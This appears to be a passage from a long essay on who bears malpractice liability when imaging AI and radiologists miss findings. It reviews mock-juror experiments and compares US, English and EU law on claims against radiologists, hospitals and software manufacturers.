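More than half of the participants found against the radiologist even without AI. Leonard Berlin, who wrote about radiology malpractice suits in the 1990s, gave a reason to expect this. In a passage reproduced in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, he argued that even lay jurors can see an abnormality once someone points it out, and that they find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. A finding against the radiologist in a case with AI therefore isn't enough to show that he is taking the AI's blame, and it needs to be compared with findings in the same case without AI.

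### When the AI was right

When the AI had found the abnormality and the radiologist dismissed its mark, the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist was 16.6 percentage points higher than without AI for the bleed and 13.5 points higher for the cancer. Both differences were statistically significant. The software made no error in these cases, though, and it seems reasonable to expect more of a radiologist who had a warning than of one working without AI.

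Bernstein calls the increase an "AI penalty". He suspects that people see AI as magic that gets everything right, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. If so, part of the penalty is unfair, because a radiologist who sees many false alarms has to dismiss most of them. The penalty also gives radiologists a reason to agree with the software against their own judgment. Bernstein told Axios he worries that they will order unnecessary follow-up scans to protect themselves.

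That report, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), appeared on November 23, 2026, and contains no new experiment. Its figures of 72.9% and 78.7% come from the 2025 study, and it also mentions a 2026 study by the same group. It leaves out the percentages that matter most for the liability sink, which are those for cases where the AI also missed the abnormality and cases without AI.

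### When both missed

When the AI missed the same finding as the radiologist, its error made no clear difference to how often mock jurors sided against the radiologist. For the bleed, 50.0% did so when the AI had also missed it, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI. For the cancer, the shares were 63.5% and 65.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The study could still have failed to detect a modest effect. If the five groups were about the same size, each had roughly 130 people. By a rough calculation, the true effect of the AI's miss could then be anywhere from 18 points less blame to 6 points more in the bleed case, and from 13 points less to 10 points more in the cancer case. A large increase in blame looks unlikely, but a small increase or a fairly substantial decrease is possible.

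The experiment doesn't support critics who claim that AI adds to the radiologist's blame. The results are compatible with the weaker claim that the radiologist keeps all the blame he would have had anyway, even though the software contributed to the miss, but they don't show that this is unfair. If two doctors overlook the same bleed, each may have been careless, and neither doctor's mistake excuses the other's.

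The radiologist has a better excuse if the software made him more likely to miss the bleed. In Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment, false "normal" labels caused radiologists to miss cancers that they nearly always found without AI. A stronger test of the critics' charge would tell some mock jurors about this effect and that the hospital had chosen to show the radiologist the label before he looked at the scan. If those jurors blamed him as much as the others did, the critics would have a much better case.

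### What error rates do

Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, this information reduced the share who sided against the radiologist from 50.0% to 34.0%, compared with 56.3% for a radiologist working without AI. The researchers suggest that reminding people that AI is imperfect makes them more forgiving of human errors of perception.

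Another possible explanation is that a 1% error rate makes the AI sound excellent, so people may infer that a bleed it missed must have been very hard to see. If so, a worse error rate should help the radiologist less, whereas under the researchers' explanation it should help him at least as much. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because the researchers tried only one error rate for each kind of AI result.

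The 1% figure is also easy to misunderstand. It is a false omission rate, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 head CTs show a bleed, and the software misses 10 of them without raising any false alarms. It reports 990 scans as normal, and only 10 of those reports, about 1%, are wrong, even though it missed half of the bleeds. The radiologist's lawyer could accurately tell the jury about the 1%, and the patient's lawyer about the 50%.

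Disclosing the AI's error rate also helped a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI, but far more in the bleed case than in the cancer case. When participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who sided against him fell from 72.9% to 48.8% for the bleed, which removed the penalty. For the cancer, it fell only from 78.7% to 73.1%. The researchers think people may have perceived the severity of the two outcomes differently. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, still expects such simple figures to influence real juries, according to *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) in *The American Journal of Managed Care*.

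### Reading the scan twice

The group's 2026 study, in *Nature Health*, varied how the radiologist worked. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case used in the study. A 50-year-old patient had signs of a stroke, and doctors ordered a head CT before giving t-PA, a drug that can make a brain bleed worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

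The researchers randomly divided 282 adults between two versions. In the first, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing the AI had flagged it. In the second, he read it without the AI and then again with the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the 142 people given the first version, 106 (74.7%) found against him, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) given the second.

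Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the 2026 study used the same hypothetical case as the earlier one. The single-read result is close to the earlier study's 72.9%, which makes the AI penalty more credible. The double-read result is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI, but this comparison is rougher because the two groups were in different experiments.

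It isn't clear why the second reading helped. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that people may reward a deliberate process, while a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. But the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions, so deference can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the single reading seemed hasty. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of looking twice from the benefit of looking first without the AI. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice and saw the AI's result both times, would help show which mattered.

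The outcome and the wrong conclusion were the same in both versions, but the blame differed by 22 percentage points. This difference supports the critics more than the AI penalty does, because an employed radiologist may not choose the workflow. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice must weigh the extra reading time against the lower liability. A hospital that chooses the single read saves time, but much of the additional blame may fall on the radiologist.

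The experiment did not include a double miss. An independent first look might protect the radiologist in that case too, but it might also persuade jurors that he had two chances to find the bleed and missed it both times.

### Following bad advice

Experiments on cancer treatment come closer to showing how people judge a doctor who follows an AI's mistake. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. They analyzed answers from 1,356, after excluding mainly those who failed comprehension checks. In the scenarios, an AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every case. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

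In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Higher ratings mean less blame.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
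|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In the scenarios where the doctor followed the AI, its advice was wrong for that patient. Both American samples rated these doctors better than doctors who had rejected correct advice. This is evidence against the idea that people blame the doctor for an AI's errors. They seem to be more forgiving when a doctor makes the same mistake as the AI than when he makes one by going against its advice. All three groups in the later study gave their lowest average rating to doctors who had rejected correct advice to use the standard dose.

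These results may not fully apply to radiology, because an oncologist has no image to check and people may be less forgiving of a radiologist who had a scan showing the bleed. The experiments also included no doctor working without AI, so they can't show whether following an AI's bad advice leads to more or less blame than making the same mistake alone.

Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to follow AI would grow as its use became more common. But among US adults, the gap between following and rejecting standard advice was 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 in 2023. The two studies recruited participants through different companies, so the decline may not be real, but the results do not support the prediction.

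### Blame for the hospital and the manufacturer

The critics' charge also requires that others who could have prevented the harm escape blame, but the two radiology experiments asked only about the radiologist. A mock juror who found against him might have blamed the manufacturer even more, but had no way to record it.

Bettelheim cites a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article by Johns Hopkins researchers, which reported that people consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think this is because people assume that the human operator controls the technology, an explanation close to Elish's account of the moral crumple zone. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians themselves more often hold developers and institutions responsible.

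Hospitals may also be blamed. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful events involving AI with those involving only a human physician. Participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. The reaction was weaker when physicians worked interactively with the AI.

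A radiologist who reviews AI output fits that description, so his involvement may partly protect the hospital. This would be consistent with the critics' account, but people who are less angry at the hospital aren't necessarily angrier at the physician. They may have been less upset overall because a doctor had been paying attention.

The survey *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* asked who should be held accountable when AI misses a cancer. Participants who had previously had an abnormal mammogram had 1.71 times the odds of choosing the hospital or the radiologist rather than the AI company or everyone together. This comparison combines the hospital and the radiologist, so it can't show which of them participants chose.

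Dina and colleagues plan a more informative experiment on AI in facial surgery. About 300 Romanian adults will rate how unavoidable the harm was and how responsible the surgeon, the hospital and the developer each are as the AI becomes more autonomous. A similar experiment using the four versions of the head CT case would test the charge against radiology much more directly.

### From mock jurors to verdicts

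Participants in the radiology experiments read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, see far more evidence and argue with one another before deciding. The participants also judged only whether the radiologist had met his duty of care, not whether his mistake had caused the injury.

Deliberation could make the differences between versions larger or smaller. Suppose that 12 jurors form their opinions independently and that a side with a majority on the first vote always wins. If each juror has a 50.0% chance of siding with the patient, the patient starts with a majority in about 39% of juries. If the chance is 72.9%, the figure is about 92%. Real juries don't follow these assumptions exactly, and a persuasive expert could reverse a first vote, but the example shows that the share of individual jurors who side with the patient is not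 the radiologist's chance of losing.

Tobia and colleagues point out that many more malpractice claims settle than go to trial, but that expectations about a jury still affect the negotiations. If insurers believe that jurors will punish a radiologist for dismissing a correct AI mark, they may pay more to settle such a case. When both the AI and the radiologist miss the finding, the experiments give insurers little reason to pay more than they would have without AI.

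## Can anyone but the radiologist be made to pay?

When a radiologist and the software both miss a bleed, the patient can in principle sue the radiologist, the hospital and the manufacturer in the United States, England and the European Union. The hospital and the manufacturer may have had more control over the error than the radiologist did, and the critics' charge depends partly on whether they avoid liability. The manufacturer is usually the hardest to sue successfully, though new European rules will soon make that easier.

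### The radiologist and the hospital in an American court

In the double miss, the woman's simplest claim is that the radiologist was negligent. According to AJMC, US law holds physicians accountable for malpractice whether or not they used AI, so she doesn't have to explain how the software failed. Another radiologist would testify about whether a competent reader should have seen the bleed. She would also have to show that a correct report would probably have prevented her brain damage. If prompt treatment prevents such damage in a hypothetical 70% of similar patients, she can probably show this. If the figure is 40%, she would lose in many courts, although some states award damages for the lost chance of recovery.

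A claim that the software should have marked the bleed needs an extra link, because a mark would have helped her only if the radiologist had believed it. In simplified form,

chance that a mark would have prevented the injury = *a* × *t*

where *a* is the chance that the radiologist would have accepted the mark and *t* the chance that treatment would then have worked. If *t* is 70% and *a* is 80%, the result is 56%, and she can still succeed. If *a* is only 60%, the result is 42% and this claim fails, while her claim against the radiologist is as strong as before. A manufacturer could therefore defend itself with evidence that radiologists often dismiss its product's correct marks. Courts rarely do this multiplication, but lawyers do argue about each link.

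She could also argue that the radiologist searched less carefully because the software flagged nothing. The relevant comparison would then be a reading without software, and the chest X-ray experiment with false "normal" labels would support her argument.

If the hospital employs the radiologist, a patient who proves his negligence can collect from the hospital under vicarious liability. But many American radiologists belong to independent practices. Ungureanu and colleagues note that a hospital can't normally be held liable for an independent doctor, but that a patient who didn't know the doctor was independent may still be able to take the hospital to court. A patient who came in through the emergency entrance and never met the radiologist would have had little reason to think he worked for anyone else.

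She can also sue the hospital for its own negligence, for instance if it never tested the software on local scans, ignored a warning about thin bleeds or allowed radiologists only a minute per head CT. She can bring this claim even if the radiologist wasn't negligent. It is her most promising claim for the unflagged scan, which the radiologist read correctly.

The hospital therefore has no general immunity. But if it will pay for the radiologist's negligence anyway, the patient has little reason to spend money proving that the hospital's purchasing and staffing were also at fault. The judgment then concerns only the radiologist's conduct, even though the hospital pays the damages.

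### Reaching an American manufacturer

It isn't clear that American product liability law applies to imaging software. According to Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability*, courts have not traditionally treated software without hardware as a product, and when it was written they had not yet addressed the question for healthcare AI. *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* argues that FDA regulation of medical software could make state courts more likely to call it a product. If a court decides that the software isn't a product, the patient can still sue the company for negligent design, as MedTech Intelligence explains, but she then has to prove that the company was careless.

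She might also complain that the company never warned anyone about thin bleeds. The manufacturer can invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets it meet its duty to warn her by adequately warning her physician. Bloomberg Law's *Risks for AI Medical Device Makers Under FDA’s New Action Plan* asks whether this defense would survive if a physician no longer controlled the device. Physician review therefore helps the manufacturer legally, because if software reported scans without a physician, there might be no intermediary to warn.

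The doctrine has limits even when a radiologist reviews the scan. It concerns warnings, so it is no defense to a claim that the company designed the software badly. The warning must also be adequate, and a line in a manual that only the hospital's IT department received might not be. Courts developed the doctrine for physicians who choose a drug or device for a patient they are treating, but a radiologist may not have helped choose the software and may never speak to the patient.

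Some device manufacturers have a stronger defense called preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law. The National Law Review explains that, for medical devices, federal law overrides certain state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A successful injury claim under state law can count as such a requirement. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval blocks many of these claims because the FDA has examined the safety and effectiveness of that particular device. Bloomberg Law reports that companies with this approval rely on the Court's interpretation.

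Clearance through a 510(k) usually gives manufacturers much less protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let claims proceed against the manufacturer of a cleared pacemaker part, because the FDA had found only that the part was substantially equivalent to an older device. Most imaging AI reaches the market through 510(k) clearance. A manufacturer could argue that the special controls for its type of software are specific enough to override state law, but it could not rely on clearance alone.

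Imaging AI companies can therefore be held liable under American law, but they have several defenses that cost money to overcome. Brian Sheppard, the law professor who worked on the mock-juror studies, told AJMC that software companies typically have little exposure, "leaving individual practitioners in hospitals holding the bag". He suspects that AI developers will get better at shielding themselves from liability.

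### How both sides can use the same documents

An adjunctive label seems to favor the manufacturer, which can tell the court that it sold an aid and instructed radiologists to review the whole scan. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* suggests that companies could reduce their litigation risk by making clear in marketing and training that AI is an adjunct to independent medical judgment. The patient can use the same label against the radiologist, as evidence that he knew he could not rely on the absence of AI marks on an image.

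The label can also help the radiologist. If it describes a protocol in which he reads the scan before the marks appear, but the hospital displayed them from the start, he can argue that the hospital didn't use the device as it was tested. The patient can ask why the company relied on radiologists to catch its device's errors without testing whether they could.

Each side can quote the 2024 multisociety statement too. The patient's expert might cite its claim that users typically identify failures before finalizing a report, and argue that a competent radiologist would have identified this one. The radiologist's expert might cite its warnings about automation bias and its point that liability may extend to developers and hospitals. The point about liability doesn't describe what a careful radiologist does, however, so a judge might give it little weight or exclude it.

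The American College of Radiology's 2026 practice parameter is probably more useful to a patient suing the hospital, because it describes concrete duties such as local testing and monitoring. A hospital that did none of this would have to explain why. Despite the College's disclaimer, an expert witness can cite the parameter as a sign of what good radiology practices do.

### An English claim

English courts judge the radiologist by a test fairly generous to doctors. Anderson, Torreggiani and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, trace it to the *Bolam* case of 1957. Under this test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible group of doctors in the same specialty would accept what he did. That group can be small. In a 1995 case the paper describes, a surgeon won although only 11 of 1,000 comparable surgeons would have chosen the same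 operation. But judges can reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Bolitho* in 1997.

If both the AI and the radiologist miss the bleed, the radiologist would need credible experts to say that a competent colleague could have overlooked it. Anderson and colleagues think a radiologist who dismisses a correct AI mark would be safer if his report mentioned the mark and explained why he disagreed. They concede that commenting on every false alarm would greatly increase the workload. No court appears to have required such comments.

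Lawton and colleagues explain why a patient would still rather sue the clinician and the employer than the manufacturer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which sets out England's product liability regime, predates modern software. Software supplied without hardware appears not to be a "product" under the Act. Even when software comes with a machine, courts consider whether it was defective when supplied, so a faulty later update may not count. The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge then available.

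She could sue the hospital for failures in its own system, such as poor training on the software. In theory she could also sue the regulator, but Lawton and colleagues consider that far-fetched because she would first have to show that it owed her a duty of care.

Once the hospital has to pay, it can try to recover part of the money. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, someone liable for an injury can seek a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage. Suppose the hospital owes £500,000 and a court finds that the manufacturer's fair share is 40%. The hospital still pays the patient the full £500,000, then recovers £200,000 from the manufacturer.

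A hospital seeking a contribution from the manufacturer has to establish that the manufacturer is liable too, so it faces most of the patient's problems with proving a defect. Its contract may also rule out a contribution. But unlike a single patient, the hospital has the software's logs, can compare thousands of scans, and may have paid for several similar injuries. If hospitals rarely pursue manufacturers despite these advantages, that would be better evidence for a liability sink than a patient's choice of defendant is.

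Lawton and colleagues also consider a future in which courts treat AI as part of the clinical team. Courts would then have to decide whether to judge the AI by the standard of a reasonable clinician or a reasonable AI system. A company could ask for the lower standard, but it would in effect be telling hospitals that its software is worse than a doctor.

### The new European directive

EU product liability law is about to go much further than English law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the cutoff from December 9 to December 8.

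The directive expressly defines software as a product. Lexaris reproduces the recital that includes AI systems, regardless of how the company supplies them. The woman in the double miss would therefore not have to argue about whether a program counts as a product.

She would have to show that the software lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One bad result isn't enough, since nobody can expect software to find every bleed. A product also isn't defective merely because a better version exists. But courts must consider foreseeable use, instructions and, for a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", any failure to fulfill that purpose. Her lawyer could argue that software for spotting bleeds is such a product. The argument would be much stronger if the software missed thin bleeds more often than the manufacturer had disclosed.

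The directive also makes evidence easier to get. If a patient presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant material, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product is defective if the company doesn't comply, or if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Once the AI Act's oversight requirements apply to medical devices, a patient could try to prove such a breach by showing that competent radiologists can't effectively oversee the product. If she succeeded, the company would have to rebut the presumption.

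A further presumption addresses the opacity that worries Lawton and colleagues. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect or its causal link to her injury is likely. The court must then presume that defect or link unless the company rebuts it.

Article 13 is the most important provision for the critics' charge. It says that a manufacturer's liability to the patient isn't reduced because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If the software was defective and the radiologist carelessly missed the bleed, the manufacturer can't use his mistake to reduce the patient's compensation. It may be able to recover a share from him or his employer afterwards, if national law allows.

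| Question in a claim against the manufacturer | United States | England | EU, new directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is standalone software a product? | Unsettled | Apparently not | Yes |
| Who has to prove a defect? | The patient | The patient | The patient, with help from presumptions |
| Does the radiologist's negligence reduce what the manufacturer owes her? | Depends on the state | Generally not, if both are liable for the same damage | No |
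| Can the contract with the hospital limit her claim? | It may affect the claim | It can't directly waive her rights | No |

The directive doesn't treat a hospital that only uses the software as a manufacturer, so the patient would sue it under national law, as she would the radiologist. The hospital could count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product, perhaps by retraining it on its own scans, and then puts the new version into service. Manufacturers also keep a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, although countries can restrict it. Covington (2025, updated August 2026) reports that Finland's draft leaves the defense out, while Germany, the Netherlands and several others keep it.

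### Unequal progress in Europe

The deadline for putting the directive into national law is December 9, 2026, and many countries looked likely to miss it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that by August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve other countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Some have surely caught up since. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the coalition press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

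Delay in adopting the EU directive into national law could matter to a patient, because she normally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't rewrite that law. Software already on the market stays under the old rules in any case. Court decisions clarifying the new rules are expected to take some time, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

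The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the center-right considered the AI Act sufficient, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

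Radiology may have lost less from the withdrawal than this debate suggests. The 2022 proposal would have eased access to evidence about high-risk AI and, under some conditions, presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. But its recitals excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice that a person considered before deciding, because the Commission reasoned that a claimant could trace the harm to that person in the usual way. Most imaging AI is used like this, and the same reasoning makes the reviewing radiologist easy to sue.

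### What courts have decided so far

Courts have decided very few cases about imaging AI. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Stanford researchers Mello and Guha (2024) looked for guidance in lawsuits over software errors and found the signals "somewhat faint". Their policy brief, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reports that they reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, including software from outside health care. Nearly three years later, Bettelheim still reported few established precedents on AI and malpractice in a field like radiology.

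The closest case to radiology that lawyers cite is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which involved a heart disease prevention program. According to HLC, the software license left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans, and the court relied on this. HLC presents the case as an example of a contract helping a company's defense. The case fits the critics' theory well, because the clinic had accepted in writing the responsibility that the company didn't want, but one decision about one license doesn't settle the law.

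Some broader claims have weaker support. AJMC reports that physicians are often held responsible in AI-related malpractice cases but gives no count. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2020 that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers liable, but they cited a 2007 book chapter, which long predates current imaging AI.

Recent lawsuits over alleged misreadings of scans show whom patients sue, although these cases are not known to involve AI errors. The defendants in a Georgia case over a stroke patient's CT scan include a hospital and two remote-reading companies (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care*). In Maine, a couple sued an individual radiologist, alleging that he failed to mention a possible clot nine hours before a stroke (AuntMinnie, *Maine couple sues radiologist for overlooking warning sign of stroke*).

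If AI had contributed to such a case, the public might never find out. The radiology report may not mention the software, and the patient's lawyer may not know to ask for its output. Most claims settle, often confidentially. A claims database that records only the specialty and the missed diagnosis would list the case as an ordinary radiology error. Claims also take years, so those for injuries from software that hospitals installed in 2025 may not reach a verdict until the end of the decade.

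The lack of precedents is therefore poor evidence that manufacturers are safe from liability or that radiologists are paying for AI's mistakes. But it does mean that the liability sink is still mostly a prediction based on how the law works, rather than a pattern documented in court.

### Moving the cost by contract

A hospital and a manufacturer can agree in advance who will pay for an error. In an indemnity, one promises to cover certain losses of the other, and a liability cap limits how much it will pay. Mello and Guha consider careful negotiation of these agreements an important way for healthcare organizations to reduce their risk.

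Foley & Lardner say AI vendors present their products as only tools and try to disclaim liability for the consequences of using them. Medical Economics (2026) calls broad disclaimers standard. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, vendors may also refuse to indemnify customers for uses outside the agreed scope, or for outputs from a model the customer has modified. A hospital that changes the software's threshold to reduce false alarms could lose indemnity for bleeds the software then misses.

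Lawyers advise hospitals to resist contract terms that limit the manufacturer's liability. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) recommends robust indemnities because AI can cause missed diagnoses, and Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* recommends caps that reflect the clinical risk instead of standard software terms. Suppose a hospital owes $500,000 for the double miss and the manufacturer's fair share is 40%. Without special terms, the manufacturer would pay $200,000. If the contract capped its liability at one year's license fee of $60,000, the hospital would pay the remaining $440,000. If the contract disclaimed all of the manufacturer's liability, the hospital would pay the full $500,000.

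These law firms describe what each side tends to ask for, but nobody seems to have published a survey of the contracts that imaging companies and hospitals sign. An employed radiologist does not negotiate the contract and may never see it, even though it can determine whether the employer has any reason to investigate the software after an error.

The new European directive will prevent these agreements from excluding or reducing the manufacturer's liability to an injured patient. A manufacturer that has paid the patient might still recover the money from the hospital if their contract and national law allow it, so the directive protects patients more than hospitals.

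### Who pays the bill

Radiologists seldom pay damages themselves. In the United States, a malpractice insurer or the employer normally pays up to the policy limit. In England, an NHS hospital covers its employees. Radiologists' savings are mainly at risk if an award exceeds their cover or if their policy excludes the way they used the software.

State law may further reduce the damages. Radiology Business' *Radiologist dodges $5M malpractice verdict* (2026) reports that a state cap on malpractice damages shielded a radiologist from a $5 million jury award over a missed blood clot. Such a cap reduces what the patient can recover. If it covers only claims against healthcare providers, it also gives the patient's lawyer a new reason to sue the software company, since a product claim might recover the difference.

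A finding of fault stays with the radiologist even when insurance pays. American insurers and hospitals must report malpractice payments made on a physician's behalf to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals check before they grant a doctor the right to practice there. The next hospital he applies to will see the record, whether or not software contributed to the miss. The radiologist Andrew Wilmot told AuntMinnie in *Radiologists navigate perilous malpractice trends* that even a radiologist who wins receives no apology or compensation for the lost workdays and sleepless nights.

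Insurers could still move some of the cost to manufacturers. The European Union directive lets a party that has taken over the patient's legal rights bring her claim, and a health insurer that pays for years of care after a brain injury may hold those rights. Such an insurer would have more money than the patient and might see the same product miss bleeds at several hospitals.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for US federal and state laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, according to Bettelheim. It also wants the law to require AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and to carry liability insurance, which the association's policy already says they should have. The shield and the insurance requirement belong together, because if a state granted the first without the second, the woman with the missed bleed could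 lose her easiest defendant and be left with a claim against a company that can't pay.
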